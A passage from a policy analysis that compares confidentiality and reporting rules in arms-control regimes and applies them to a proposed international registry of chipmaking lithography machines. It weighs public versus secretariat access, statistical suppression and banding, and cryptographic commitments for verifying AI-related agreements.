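EUV machines use light of about 13.5 nanometres, so they meet the first condition, a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. The most advanced DUV machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so the entry covered them only if they met the condition on feature size. Those thresholds date from January 2022. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, the members last agreed changes to the lists in December 2025, so the current wording may differ.

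#### What members tell one another

Members don't necessarily report the sale of an item on the control list. Under the 2014 text of the Arrangement's founding document, what they report depends on where the item appears:

| Part of the dual-use list | Refused licences | Licences issued or transfers made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | Totals, twice a year | No notification |
| Sensitive and Very Sensitive items | Each refusal, within 60 days at most | Totals, twice a year |

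If lithography machines are ordinary items, the other members hear about the machines a government refused to sell but not about those it sold. For sensitive items they hear about both, but in more detail about refusals. A refusal notice should name the intended buyer and the stated use, whereas a sale notice needs only the item, the number of units and the destination country.

These notices also cover only exports to non-members. A Dutch sale of a machine to South Korea would produce no notice because both countries are members, but a sale to China could, because China is not. The Arms Control Association lists the absence of China and other large arms exporters as one of the Arrangement's limitations.

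There are no inspections, and each government decides for itself what to export. The closest thing to a check is a rule for sensitive items. If, for example, Japan refuses a licence and Germany approves an essentially identical sale within three years, Germany must tell all members within 60 days. Japan can complain, but its refusal doesn't oblige Germany to refuse too. Members may also ask one another about particular transfers through diplomatic channels.

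#### Secrecy without a procedure for leaks

The confidentiality rule is two sentences long. Information that members exchange "will remain confidential and be treated as privileged diplomatic communications", and the same applies to any use or discussion of it. The rule does not distinguish between levels of sensitivity.

The Wassenaar Arrangement publishes its control lists, its guidelines for exporters and governments, and a yearly statement from the chair. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that the members updated the lists to take account of security developments, new technology and market trends. Outsiders can learn from the lists which machines need a licence, but the Arrangement doesn't publish the notices that would show how many licences its members granted or refused.

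The founding document has no provision for investigating or penalizing a leak. A government that leaked could presumably block any collective response, because decisions need consensus. Because the exchange is voluntary, members that distrust one another can easily share less. Ukraine and Russia, for example, are both members, and each would have good reason to leave out anything that might help the other.

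### Leaks and the view from outside

These rules cover what should happen after a leak, but they don't measure how often leaks happen. The OPCW's Director-General must report to members every year on breaches, alleged breaches and the action taken. This gives members a regular count, though it can't include leaks that nobody noticed.

Documents may be most likely to leak after they reach governments. News agencies have often quoted restricted IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear programme soon after the Agency circulated them to its members. This doesn't prove that a government leaked them, and because the reports deal with a state's compliance, they are a poor guide to how well the Agency protects a company's trade secrets. But it's hard to identify the source of a leak when dozens of governments have the same document.

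Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging for themselves whether a state is complying. Inspections partly address this problem, because someone other than the state checks its figures. Outsiders still have to trust that the inspectors were thorough and that governments will act on the findings. Neither paragraph 5 nor the OPCW's policy gives the public a right to see the findings on a particular state.

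The objection is harder to answer for the Wassenaar Arrangement and for confidential arms reports, because outsiders can't see the data and have no inspectors to rely on.

| Arrangement | Who may read unpublished data | Who checks the data | What the public learns | What happens after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | The Secretariat and all member governments | No inspectors; governments can compare reports if they choose | The contents of public reports, and which states reported confidentially | No set procedure; arbitration only if both sides agree |
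| Nuclear safeguards (INFCIRC/153) | IAEA staff who need the data, and the Board as far as necessary | The IAEA, partly through its own measurements | Summaries, if the Board decides and the states concerned agree | Consultation, then the Board, then binding arbitration; possible claims for damage |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All member governments for declarations; OPCW staff who need the data | OPCW inspectors | General information; details about a state only with its consent | Investigation, penalties for staff and possible prosecution; mediation of disputes; no liability for the OPCW |
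| Wassenaar Arrangement | All member governments | No inspectors; members can question one another | The control lists, guidelines and a yearly statement | No set procedure; any joint response needs consensus |

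## How far does the arms trade record apply to a registry of lithography machines?

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members control exports of advanced lithography machines, but they keep no shared record of where the machines are. Several proposals for AI agreements come close to including one. The Arms Trade Treaty is a useful guide to how well such a record would work only if the machines can be reported the way arms are and the governments that have them behave like the treaty's other members.

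### Why lithography machines?

McGuire (2025) testified to a US House committee that equipment accounts for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory, or fab. Lithography machines get the most attention because few companies can build them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, which print the finest patterns. None has ever been approved for export to China, according to The Straits Times (*Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*).

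The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that this denial has kept the output of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to a fraction of what the US-led industry produces. But it says SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, has repurposed older immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water to get finer lines. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese engineers have used such machines to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips by exposing each wafer several times, at higher cost and with more waste. A registry limited to EUV machines would therefore miss the machines used to make China's own AI chips.

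### What a registry would be for

The registry's main purpose would be to find undeclared chip production. Inspectors would start with every machine the makers have built, subtract those that owners have scrapped, and match the rest to declared fabs. Any machine left over would be in storage, in transit, or in an undeclared fab. The count would also help inspectors check declared fabs. A machine can print only so many wafers a day, so the owner of a fab that has 20 machines but declares the output of four would have to explain the difference.

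Hidden fabs may not be the most urgent problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider secret fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible today because they are too large and complex to hide. They expect hidden data centres to become unmanageable first. Of about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and a registry of lithography machines would not help find the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chipmaking equipment becomes more valuable as dangerous systems need less computing power and smaller fabs become sufficient.

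A second argument for tracking the machines is that they last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas chipmaking capacity can produce new ones for many years. They worry about a country that joins an agreement, builds up a chip industry as a member, and then leaves. A record of its machines would show the other members what it could produce.

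### Which proposals include one?

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, three include fab inspections and two include export controls on fab equipment. Their tables have no category for a registry of fab equipment. Someone may have proposed one elsewhere, but it is evidently not a standard part of these plans.

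The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes closest. It counts lithography machines as chipmaking equipment, which members may not sell or transfer unless the agreement's technical body authorises and tracks the transfer. Transfers between members also need the consent of an executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The presumption is to refuse transfers to non-members.

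The draft's rules for AI chips are closer to a true registry. Within 120 days, each member must submit the location, type and quantity of the chips in its larger clusters, with serial numbers where available. It must then update the list at least every 90 days. The article on chip production doesn't require a similar list of the machines already in fabs, although anyone monitoring the fabs would presumably compile one.

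Other proposals contain parts of the idea:

- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests unique IDs and a registry for advanced chips, but only export controls for EUV machines.
- *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on EUV machines, surveillance to detect new fabs, and inspections of existing ones.
- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inventory audits in its fab inspections, and has firms document the movement of components along the supply chain.

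A US amendment proposed in June 2026 and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have a government agency identify "chokepoint" chipmaking equipment and facilities every year. The exercise would be national rather than international.

No published proposal seems to specify who could read a registry of lithography machines. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the article on chip production does not specify who could read the equipment records, and a separate article covers information sharing. The United States and China would have to see some details of each transfer to vote on it. The draft is more explicit about large AI training runs, requiring the technical body to share information about them with both countries. It leaves open what any other member could learn about a machine in, say, South Korea.

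### The machines, their makers and their buyers

ASML sold 300 new lithography machines and 27 used ones in 2025, down from 380 and 38 the year before, according to ASML (2026). Its total sales were €32.7 billion, of which €8.2 billion came from servicing and upgrading machines already in use. Dividing the remainder by the number of machines gives a rough average price:

(€32.7 billion − €8.2 billion) ÷ 327 ≈ €75 million

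The true average is a little lower, because ASML also sells some inspection equipment. EUV machines cost several times as much as most DUV machines, so few buyers pay close to the average. The same calculation for 2024 gives about €52 million. The average probably rose after 2024 because ASML sold a more expensive mix of machines, since its *2025 Annual Report* describes strong sales of its latest EUV model.

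The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon make most of the other machines, but neither sells EUV machines. Nikon makes immersion DUV machines, while Canon concentrates on older types. A registry that covered only EUV and immersion DUV machines would therefore depend mostly on ASML's records and, to a lesser extent, on Nikon's.

ASML alone sold more than 700 machines in two years, and owners keep them for a long time, so the world's stock must number in the thousands. ASML's customers include TSMC of Taiwan, which fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and Samsung of South Korea. China is also a large market. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, calculated that state-owned firms provided 69% of the revenue that leading chip equipment makers earned there in 2024.

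China is also starting to make its own machines. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-backed company, leads production of Chinese immersion DUV machines. Five are planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, with SMIC among the first buyers, according to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026), a Russian report that cites The Information. These are only plans, and the numbers are far smaller than ASML's, but a registry that relied on three foreign makers would start to miss machines within a year or two.

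### What is already public

ASML publishes how many machines it sells each quarter and what share of its sales goes to each region. China's share of its machine sales was 36% in the last quarter of 2025, 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second. These are shares of revenue, so they don't show how many machines went to China or who bought them.

Export licences contain more information, but mostly only governments can see it. The Netherlands requires licences for some immersion DUV machines bound for China. Japan has required them since July 2023 for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, whatever the destination, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. A licensing office normally knows who is buying the equipment it approves and what they intend to use it for. But its records end with the export, and a licence doesn't prove that the machine ever left the country.

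Customs offices publish the value, and often the quantity, of trade in chipmaking machines by country. Combined with company accounts, these statistics give a fair idea of which countries are buying and when. They can't show which fab has a machine, whether it is running, or whether its first owner still has it.

Even for China, the country that governments watch most closely, the best public figure is an estimate. IO+ reports that more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs. A registry that published only national totals would improve on this slightly. Serial numbers, sites and current holders would be new information, but companies and governments have the most reason to protect those details.

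### A year's trade and a stock of machines

An arms report covers one year's exports and imports. A registry has to keep track of a stock:

machines at the end of the year = machines at the start + new deliveries + machines moved in − machines moved out − machines scrapped

If one Chinese chipmaker sells a machine to another, no export or import takes place, so an arms-style report would have no entry for the sale. The nearest equivalent in arms reporting is the data on military holdings that governments can choose to send to the UN Register.

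Mistakes also last longer in a record of stock. A government that skips an arms report leaves a hole in that year's data and no other. In a registry, one unrecorded move makes the entry wrong until somebody checks it. Suppose that 2% of machines move each year without anyone updating the record, and that none of them returns. After five years, the registry would have the wrong location for about one machine in ten:

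1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

A missed report would do less lasting harm than it does under the Arms Trade Treaty if governments declared their whole stock each time, as Scher and colleagues propose for chips, because each complete inventory would correct earlier errors. If governments reported only changes, a missed report would do more lasting harm than it does under the treaty.

A machine's entry can also go out of date even if the machine doesn't move. ASML made a "significant number" of upgrades to its latest EUV standard at customers' sites in 2025, so the model recorded at delivery may understate what a machine can do now. Two Chinese memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A registry would need to show that such machines are in storage, because an inspector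 who found them missing from the production line might otherwise suspect a hidden fab.

Scrapping is an obvious loophole, since a government could declare a machine destroyed and move it. For AI chips, the draft by Scher and colleagues counts broken or surplus items as working until the technical body has had their destruction certified. The same rule would suit lithography machines and should probably also cover major parts, because an owner can keep one machine running with parts from another.

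#### Serial numbers

The treaty's reporting form doesn't include serial numbers, and nobody could track each rifle anyway when governments report exporting more than a million small arms a year. There are only a few hundred new lithography machines a year, so tracking each one is practical.

Serial numbers would remove several of the problems with arms reports. A clerk would look up one number instead of repeating the six-step check used for Australia's Leopard tank. If two fabs claimed the same machine, or neither did, the discrepancy would be obvious, whereas a table of national totals might hide it. The choice between reporting authorised and actual transfers would also matter much less, because a machine that is licensed for export but not yet shipped is still at its old address.

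#### Makers' records

Researchers mostly have to check one government's arms report against another's, but a lithography registry could also draw on the makers' records of what they sold and serviced. Servicing and upgrades bring in a quarter of ASML's revenue, so the company has a strong commercial reason to know where its machines are. It also has regular opportunities to find out because, according to IO+, yields at Chinese fabs would degrade within 12 to 18 months without its maintenance.

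A missing government report would then matter less. If South Korea filed its report late, ASML's and Nikon's records would still cover most of the country's machines.

US policy could destroy this source. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt US restrictions and would end the servicing of machines in China. ASML's engineers would stop visiting, and within a few years its knowledge of the machines there could be badly out of date. According to IO+, critics also warn that Chinese chipmakers could take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. Supporters would answer that a machine nobody can maintain is less of a threat. That is reasonable if the aim is to weaken China's chip industry, but anyone who wants an agreement with China that both sides can verify would lose more than they gained.

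Makers' records are also much less independent when the maker is a state-backed company in the country under inspection, as Shanghai Aishengna would be. They also show who paid for a machine, who may not be its user. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies hide behind other entities to keep their access to US technology. A registry would need to record the operator of each machine as well as its legal owner.

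#### Inspectors

Even if the Arms Trade Treaty had inspectors, they would struggle to check arms that an army had already distributed. Advanced lithography machines would be easier to check because each is roughly the size of a bus, needs an extremely clean room, and takes months to install. Inspectors could visit a fab, read the serial numbers and compare them with the registry in a day or so.

Inspections make a false entry riskier for the government that submits it. Inspectors can see that a machine is missing from where it should be, but they can't find one at an address they don't know about. Fab owners may also resist inspections, because the number and arrangement of machines can reveal a good deal about a company's capacity and methods.

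### How chipmaking states report under the treaty

The treaty's overall rates include dozens of states with no advanced chip industry. The table uses Stohl and Bramlett's October 2025 data to show six members that have such an industry or supply one.

| State | Role in chipmaking | Report on 2024 | On time? | Withheld information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Home of ASML | Public | Yes | Yes |
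| Japan | Home of Nikon and Canon; fabs | Public | Yes | Not indicated |
| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix fabs | Public | No | Yes |
| China | SMIC and other fabs; new makers | Confidential | Yes | Outsiders can't tell |
| Germany | Optics for ASML; fabs | Public | No | Not indicated |
| Ireland | Intel fabs | Public | Yes | Yes |

All six had sent every report they owed, a much better record than that of the membership as a whole.

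The Netherlands and Japan, home to the three established makers, differ in how they report. The Dutch government leaves out some quantities for exports to Ukraine, whereas Japan gives the quantity and value of each small-arms export and attaches tables that use customs codes. But Japan reported no exports of major weapons for 2024, so it had fewer sensitive sales to disclose. South Korea reports the exports it authorised and has indicated that it withheld some information, though no prominent war explains why.

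The United States and Taiwan, two of the most important places for a registry, are missing from the table. Stohl and Bramlett list all 116 states that were members of the treaty in October 2025, and neither is among them. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but told the United Nations in 2019 that it did not intend to join. In January 2026 it also included the voluntary UN Register in a list, published in the Federal Register (2026), of UN bodies it was withdrawing from. Taiwan is not a UN member, and its absence from the treaty reflects its diplomatic status as much as any view of arms reporting.

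Neither case shows that a lithography registry would fail. US chemical companies must comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Congress put into domestic law in 1998. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. These precedents are more relevant to the United States and Taiwan than the Arms Trade Treaty is, because there is no record of how either would report under that treaty.

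Participation matters more for a registry than for the treaty. The treaty gained members for a decade without the United States and still collected useful data. A registry that received reports from 95% of its members could still be nearly useless for finding undeclared production if the missing 5% included Taiwan or the United States, where so many of the most advanced machines are.

### Which findings carry over?

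The reporting gaps caused by weak administrations probably wouldn't recur in a registry of lithography machines. None of the 23 states that had never reported by October 2025 is a significant chipmaker, and governments that license exports of these machines have the staff to fill in a form about them. But administrative capacity doesn't guarantee timely reporting. France has chip factories and was overdue with its report on 2024.

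Late reporting is likely to recur in a registry. South Korea and Germany both missed the 2025 deadline, and it's hard to believe that either lacked the means to meet it. The damage would depend on the reporting schedule. Under the treaty, a January transfer need not be reported for almost seventeen months, which is long enough to move a lithography machine, install it and start production. With updates every 90 days, the registry might still record the move before the machine had printed many wafers, even if a government reported several weeks late.

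Confidential reporting would probably be common from the start. China has kept every one of its annual reports under the treaty confidential. It does publish its exports of major weapons in the UN Register, but the current locations of its lithography machines are more sensitive, because the United States is trying to cut off its access to such equipment. China would be unlikely to publish those locations, and Taiwan would have reason to keep its own confidential because of the risk of missile strikes.

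Entries in a registry would also vary in detail, though in a different way. Each entry would describe one machine, so governments couldn't merge destinations as Norway does or report only a total as Iceland does, but they could still be vague about other details. "Location" might mean a building, an industrial park or a city, and "holder" might mean a parent company with a dozen fabs. A registry would have to make the site, the operator and the machine's current model compulsory, or it would soon have many entries too vague for an inspector to use.

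The treaty's record is least informative about companies. Governments buy most of the major weapons in arms reports and decide what to reveal about their own forces. Most lithography machines outside China belong to private firms that compete with one another, and a list of Samsung's machines would help TSMC estimate how many chips Samsung could make next year. Those firms would lobby their governments before the first report was due, and eleven years of arms reports don't show how well a government would resist them.

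## Which registry data should be public, and which kept with a secretariat?

The agreement that creates a lithography registry would have to settle who may read it, because chipmakers would lobby over access before anyone had filed a record. The agreement could make all the data public, open it only to member governments, keep it with the secretariat, or set access field by field and publish totals. There is a serious case for each design, but the arms trade record points towards setting access field by field. The main reason is that states under the treaty must publish or restrict a whole table, which hides a lot of harmless data.

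### The case for each design

Publishing everything would let the most people check the data. An engineer who works on a machine at an undeclared site could look up its serial number, find nothing, and tell a journalist or a foreign government. Scher and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to help enforce their proposed limits on AI research, and whistleblowers are more useful if they can see what their government has declared. The public also wouldn't have to trust the secretariat.

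Letting member governments read everything suits an agreement between rivals. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding AI chips. They are unlikely to be more trusting about chipmaking machines, or to accept a secretariat's assurance. If each can read the other's records, it can compare them with satellite images and its own intelligence without telling anyone what it knows.

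A secretariat that shares nothing might receive the most complete records, because governments and companies that fear their rivals may tell a neutral body things they would tell nobody else. Also, hardly anyone except inspectors needs the machines' exact addresses.

The argument for deciding field by field what to publish is that a single rule for a whole record has to be strict enough for its most sensitive entry. Separate rules would let a government keep that entry confidential and publish the rest.

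### One machine's record

In this invented example, the country of Arland has one chipmaker, Corvane, which has bought immersion DUV machines from a foreign maker, Veld. The table gives Arland's entry for one of these machines, and the last column shows one possible way to divide access by field.

| Field | Entry | What a reader could learn | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | D-0417 | Veld's output, from enough serial numbers | Member governments |
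| Model | Immersion DUV, 2026 version | How fine a pattern the machine can print | Member governments |
| Maker | Veld | Who supplies Corvane | Member governments |
| Owner | Corvane | The company's capacity | Secretariat |
| Site | Fab 2, north hall | Where to steal or attack it | Secretariat |
| Installation date | 9 March 2027 | When a new production line opened | Secretariat; member governments see the year |
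| Operating status | In production | Whether the company has idle machines | Member governments |
| Last service | 22 August 2028 | Maintenance trouble, or a maker's withdrawal | Secretariat |

If Arland's records were all public, a rival of Corvane could read the entry for every machine in Fab 2 and estimate how many chips the fab could make. If only member governments could read them, the rival might get the same information from its own government. If only the secretariat had them, Corvane's information would be best protected, but Arland's neighbours wouldn't know that the machine existed. Under the division in the table, the neighbours learn that Arland has this machine and that it is running, but not which building it is in.

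Even a serial number can give something away. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the numbers on captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was making. If a maker numbers its machines from 1 and someone sees four of the numbers, the highest of which is 60, the usual estimate of the total is

60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74

Publishing serial numbers could reveal how many machines a maker sells. This would matter little to ASML, which already publishes that figure, but it might matter to a Chinese maker that doesn't. The registry could give each machine its own random number and leave the maker's serial number with the secretariat.

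### Twelve shipped, eleven declared

Suppose Veld declares that it has shipped 12 machines to Arland, and Arland declares 11. The explanation may be innocent. The twelfth machine could be in a crate at the port, or Corvane may have sold it or stripped it for parts. The operating status field therefore needs options for machines in transit and in storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that firms document both storage and transfers along the chip supply chain, for components as well as finished goods.

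| Design | Who could notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Anyone who compares the two lists | Publish the serial number, question Corvane, and press governments to act |
| Member governments read everything | Any government that compares the lists | Ask Arland privately, check its own intelligence, and request an inspection |
| Secretariat alone | The secretariat | Ask Arland and Veld to explain, send inspectors, and report to the members' council |
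| Field by field, with totals | The secretariat and any government that compares the lists; the public would learn only that a machine is missing | Governments and the secretariat could act as above, and outsiders could ask why the case was still open |

The table assumes that the agreement provides for inspections. Without them, even the secretariat could do little more than write letters.

Every government in the Arms Trade Treaty can read the others' reports, but there is little sign that officials compare them. Many governments would leave the comparison to someone else, and an ally of Arland might prefer not to ask about a gap. The secretariat's software should therefore compare the lists as soon as both have arrived, whichever design the members choose.

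The software would have to compare serial numbers, because totals can agree by accident. If Corvane hid one of Veld's machines and bought a used one from a dealer abroad, Arland could declare 12 and the totals would match. Comparing serial numbers would reveal one missing machine and one that Veld had never shipped to Arland.

Publishing everything can also help a state hide machines. If Veld's list appears before Arland files, Arland can declare exactly those 12 machines and leave out any that Veld doesn't know about. Neither side should see the other's list until both have filed. This is easier to arrange if the lists go to a secretariat first, even if the secretariat publishes both the next day.

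### What would governments and companies accept?

The arms trade record suggests that requiring all reports to be public would reduce participation somewhat. Governments had filed 72 reports covering 2024 by October 2025, and such a rule might have prevented up to a dozen of them. The states most likely to stop reporting include several small islands, which a lithography registry could do without. But the registry would be nearly useless without China, which has never published an annual report under the treaty.

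Public reporting may also attract members. Wilton Park suggests that transparent reporting could help states outside the Arms Trade Treaty understand what joining would involve, and make competition between exporters fairer. The point about fairness may apply to chipmakers, since Samsung would object less to reporting its machines if it could see that TSMC did the same. A public list of who has filed would be enough to show that. Public reports seem less useful for explaining a lithography agreement to potential members, because the few countries with advanced machines have lawyers and officials who can read it themselves.

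Some states might not trust even the secretariat, since it would employ foreigners and could leak. Scher and colleagues propose building their agreement in stages, starting with measures to increase confidence and transparency. A registry could likewise begin with makers' deliveries and national inventories, and add sites once inspections had started. But the members shouldn't open old records to new readers without the consent of the governments that filed them, because governments would then doubt any later promise of confidentiality.

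#### Thieves, saboteurs and military planners

The usual security objection to public data is that it would help criminals and enemies. Theft is probably the smaller worry, because a machine the size of a bus is hard to steal, although a thief might want its parts or software. Sabotage and missile strikes are more serious. The addresses of large fabs are easy to find, but an attacker who also knew the building and hall could target the machines more precisely.

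Restricting the records to member governments wouldn't keep them from the military planners who worry Taiwan or China, because those planners work for governments that would need to be members. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes the same difficulty in talks over North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete declaration of sites, and North Korea feared that the declaration would serve as a target list if the talks collapsed.

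There is a good argument for giving the machines' exact locations only to the secretariat, though its database would then become the best single target for spies. The secretariat could store the locations separately from the rest of each record and log every time an employee opened one, as the chemical weapons inspectorate does with its confidential files.

#### A lenient secretariat

If only the secretariat held the data, it might find the gap in Arland's list and do nothing, because it would depend on its members for money and might not want to drive out an important one. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had found no problems or had ignored several.

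A published balance for the whole world would help:

machines unaccounted for = machines delivered − machines scrapped with proof − machines declared by holders

With invented figures, and Arland's as the only missing machine:

4,000 − 150 − 3,849 = 1

The registry should count each machine once, by serial number, so that two countries claiming the same machine can't conceal a missing one. The secretariat could also publish how long each case had been open. Outsiders could compare the yearly deliveries with the sales that ASML and other makers publish, as long as the registry used the same categories, but they would have no similar check on the number of machines that holders declare.

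If member governments could read the serial numbers, any of them could repeat the calculation and contradict a secretariat that had left out Arland's machine. This is the main reason to give governments more than the totals. An automatic rule would also help, such as one that sends every unexplained gap to the members' council after 60 days.

Parliaments are another possible check. France told the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting in March 2026 about a parliamentary body devoted to its arms export policy. Members of such a body could read their own country's registry entries in confidence and question ministers about them. This check would work only in countries where parliament is free to object.

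### When a total gives away a company

Publishing national totals seems like a safe compromise until a country has only a few machines. Suppose Arland's neighbour has three, all of which belong to one company. Each can expose 4,000 wafers a day, and each of the company's wafers has to go through a machine of this type 40 times. The national total of three then reveals the company's maximum output:

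3 × 4,000 ÷ 40 = 300 wafers a day

A customer negotiating a price, or a competitor planning a new fab, would find that useful.

A national total can reveal how many machines a company has if the country has only one or two owners. In Ireland, the total for advanced machines would be roughly Intel's own count. If South Korea published its total number of EUV machines, Samsung could subtract its own and learn how many SK Hynix had, and SK Hynix could work out Samsung's number the same way. Few countries have these machines and few companies own them, so this problem would affect much of the registry.

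In September 2023 the Dutch government introduced a national licence requirement focused on ASML's DUV machines. It leaves those licences out of its public figures on dual-use exports because they would be "easily traced back to specific companies", according to Reuters' *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China from 'dual use' export* (2025). China was the sixth-largest destination for Dutch dual-use goods in 2023, with €253 million, in the figures the government sent to parliament. Reuters calculated that China would have been first if the figures had included ASML's sales.

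The omission therefore misled readers about the most important customer. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, objected that accurate assessments of military capabilities help prevent conflict. The government does disclose licences for EUV machines, because EU rules require it, even though only ASML makes them. It can evidently tolerate publishing figures that are traceable to ASML when required to.

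#### Suppression

The simplest remedy is suppression, which means leaving out any figure that gives too much away. Suppose a region contains three countries:

| Country | Machines | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Arland | 11 | Hidden |
| Neighbour | 3 | Hidden |
| Third country | 16 | 16 |
| Region | 30 | 30 |

The secretariat has to hide a second country's figure along with the neighbour's three machines. Otherwise, anyone could recover the neighbour's figure by subtracting the other two from the regional total. Even with both hidden, Corvane can work out that the neighbour has three machines because it knows that Arland has declared 11. To prevent this, the secretariat would have to hide the regional total too, or combine the region with another one. With so few countries in the registry, readers could soon be left with little more than a world total.

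#### Banding

Banding replaces exact numbers with ranges, such as 1–5, 6–20 and 21–50. The neighbour's three machines would appear as "1–5", so a competitor could estimate only that the neighbour makes 100 to 500 wafers a day.

One drawback is that ranges hide changes as well as companies. Arland would be in the 6–20 band whether it had 11 machines or 12, so the public could not see the discrepancy. It could also go from six machines to 20, more than tripling its capacity, without its published entry changing. Readers also can't add up ranges to check them against the makers' total deliveries. And a move between ranges can reveal an exact count. If a country moves from "1–5" to "6–20" in a quarter when it received one machine, it must have six.

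For most purposes, the best option is probably to publish an exact world total for each type of machine, plus national ranges for countries with at least three owners of similar size. With only two owners, each could subtract its own machines from the national figure and estimate how many the other has. The owners need to be of similar size because if one has nearly all the machines, the national figure is close to its own count.

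#### Anonymised totals from confidential reports

Stohl and Bramlett recommend that the Arms Trade Treaty's Secretariat publish "anonymized, aggregated data" from confidential reports. Outsiders currently learn only who filed them. The Secretariat already has the data, and a combined total would show how much of the reported arms trade is not public.

But the small-numbers problem applies here too. Of the 22 states that reported confidentially on 2024, five had published their imports of major weapons in the UN Register, so a reader could subtract those imports from the combined total. The remainder would come from China and other states that mostly buy few heavy weapons. It would therefore put an upper limit on China's unpublished imports. China might well object, or leave more out of its next report.

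The proposal would work better in a lithography registry, where the totals could cover every member, including those with no figures to keep confidential. The secretariat would still have to check before each release what a well-informed reader could work out by subtracting known figures from the totals.

### Publishing a fingerprint of a record

A registry can also publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. The commitment relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different hash. If the function is good, nobody has a practical way to recover the text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash.

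For Arland's machine it would work like this:

1. Arland writes out the record and adds a long random number.
2. It runs both through the hash function and publishes the resulting fingerprint.
3. When a dispute arises a year later, it gives an inspector the record and the random number.
4. The inspector runs them through the same function. If the result matches the published fingerprint, Arland has not changed the record.

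The random number is needed because Corvane has only a few buildings and models. Without it, a rival could compute the fingerprint of every plausible record until one matched. Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, which the other side supplies, to prove that the state made its commitment after receiving that number.

They also show how to reveal one entry at a time. Fingerprints are combined in pairs, and the results are paired again until one fingerprint represents the whole declaration. The state publishes that fingerprint. Later it can disclose one site and prove that it was in the declaration, without disclosing any other. For a registry of 4,000 machines, each proof would need only 12 other fingerprints, one from each round of pairing, because 12 rounds can cover up to 4,096 entries.

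Philippe and colleagues place a grid of 151,200 points over a map of North Korea, with an entry for every point, including the empty ones. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the point, and North Korea would have to open that entry. If the entry was empty, inspectors would visit. A lithography registry could have an entry for each serial number. Veld would name the 12 machines it had shipped, and Arland would open those 12 entries, one of which would be empty.

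Commitments would also prevent Arland from copying Veld's list. Each could publish a fingerprint of its list on the same day and hand over the list itself the day after, when neither could change its list to match the other's. A public fingerprint would also stop the secretariat from quietly editing a record to cover up its mistake.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea to objects that move. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments that grows whenever someone moves, inspects or dismantles the warhead. Each step comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Arland could use such a proof to show that a machine had gone from one declared site to another, without naming either site. Perry and Zhukov combine American and Russian hash functions, so that the system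 stays secure if either function does. An agreement with China would presumably need a Chinese hash function as well.

#### What commitments cannot do

A commitment prevents Arland from changing a record later without detection, but it can't show that the record is true or complete. If Arland leaves out the twelfth machine, or gives the wrong building for it, the record's fingerprint looks like any other.

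Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that such a system relies on accurate data. They argue that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep accurate warhead databases, since a lost warhead is dangerous and foreign intelligence might expose false records. Corvane also has good reasons to keep accurate records, because its machines are worth tens of millions of euros each. But the argument is weaker for a registry, because Arland's government could leave one machine out of its declaration without changing the records that Corvane uses to run its fab.

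Checking whether Arland's list is complete would therefore still require Veld's list, inspections, or intelligence. Outsiders would gain little from a fingerprint until someone disclosed the record behind it, and the agreement would have to specify who could demand disclosure. Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Researchers have found two different documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, which was once standard. A state that could do this with registry records could prepare two versions of a record and later reveal whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions and making new commitments if one of the functions comes under suspicion.

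### Rules that the arms reports suggest

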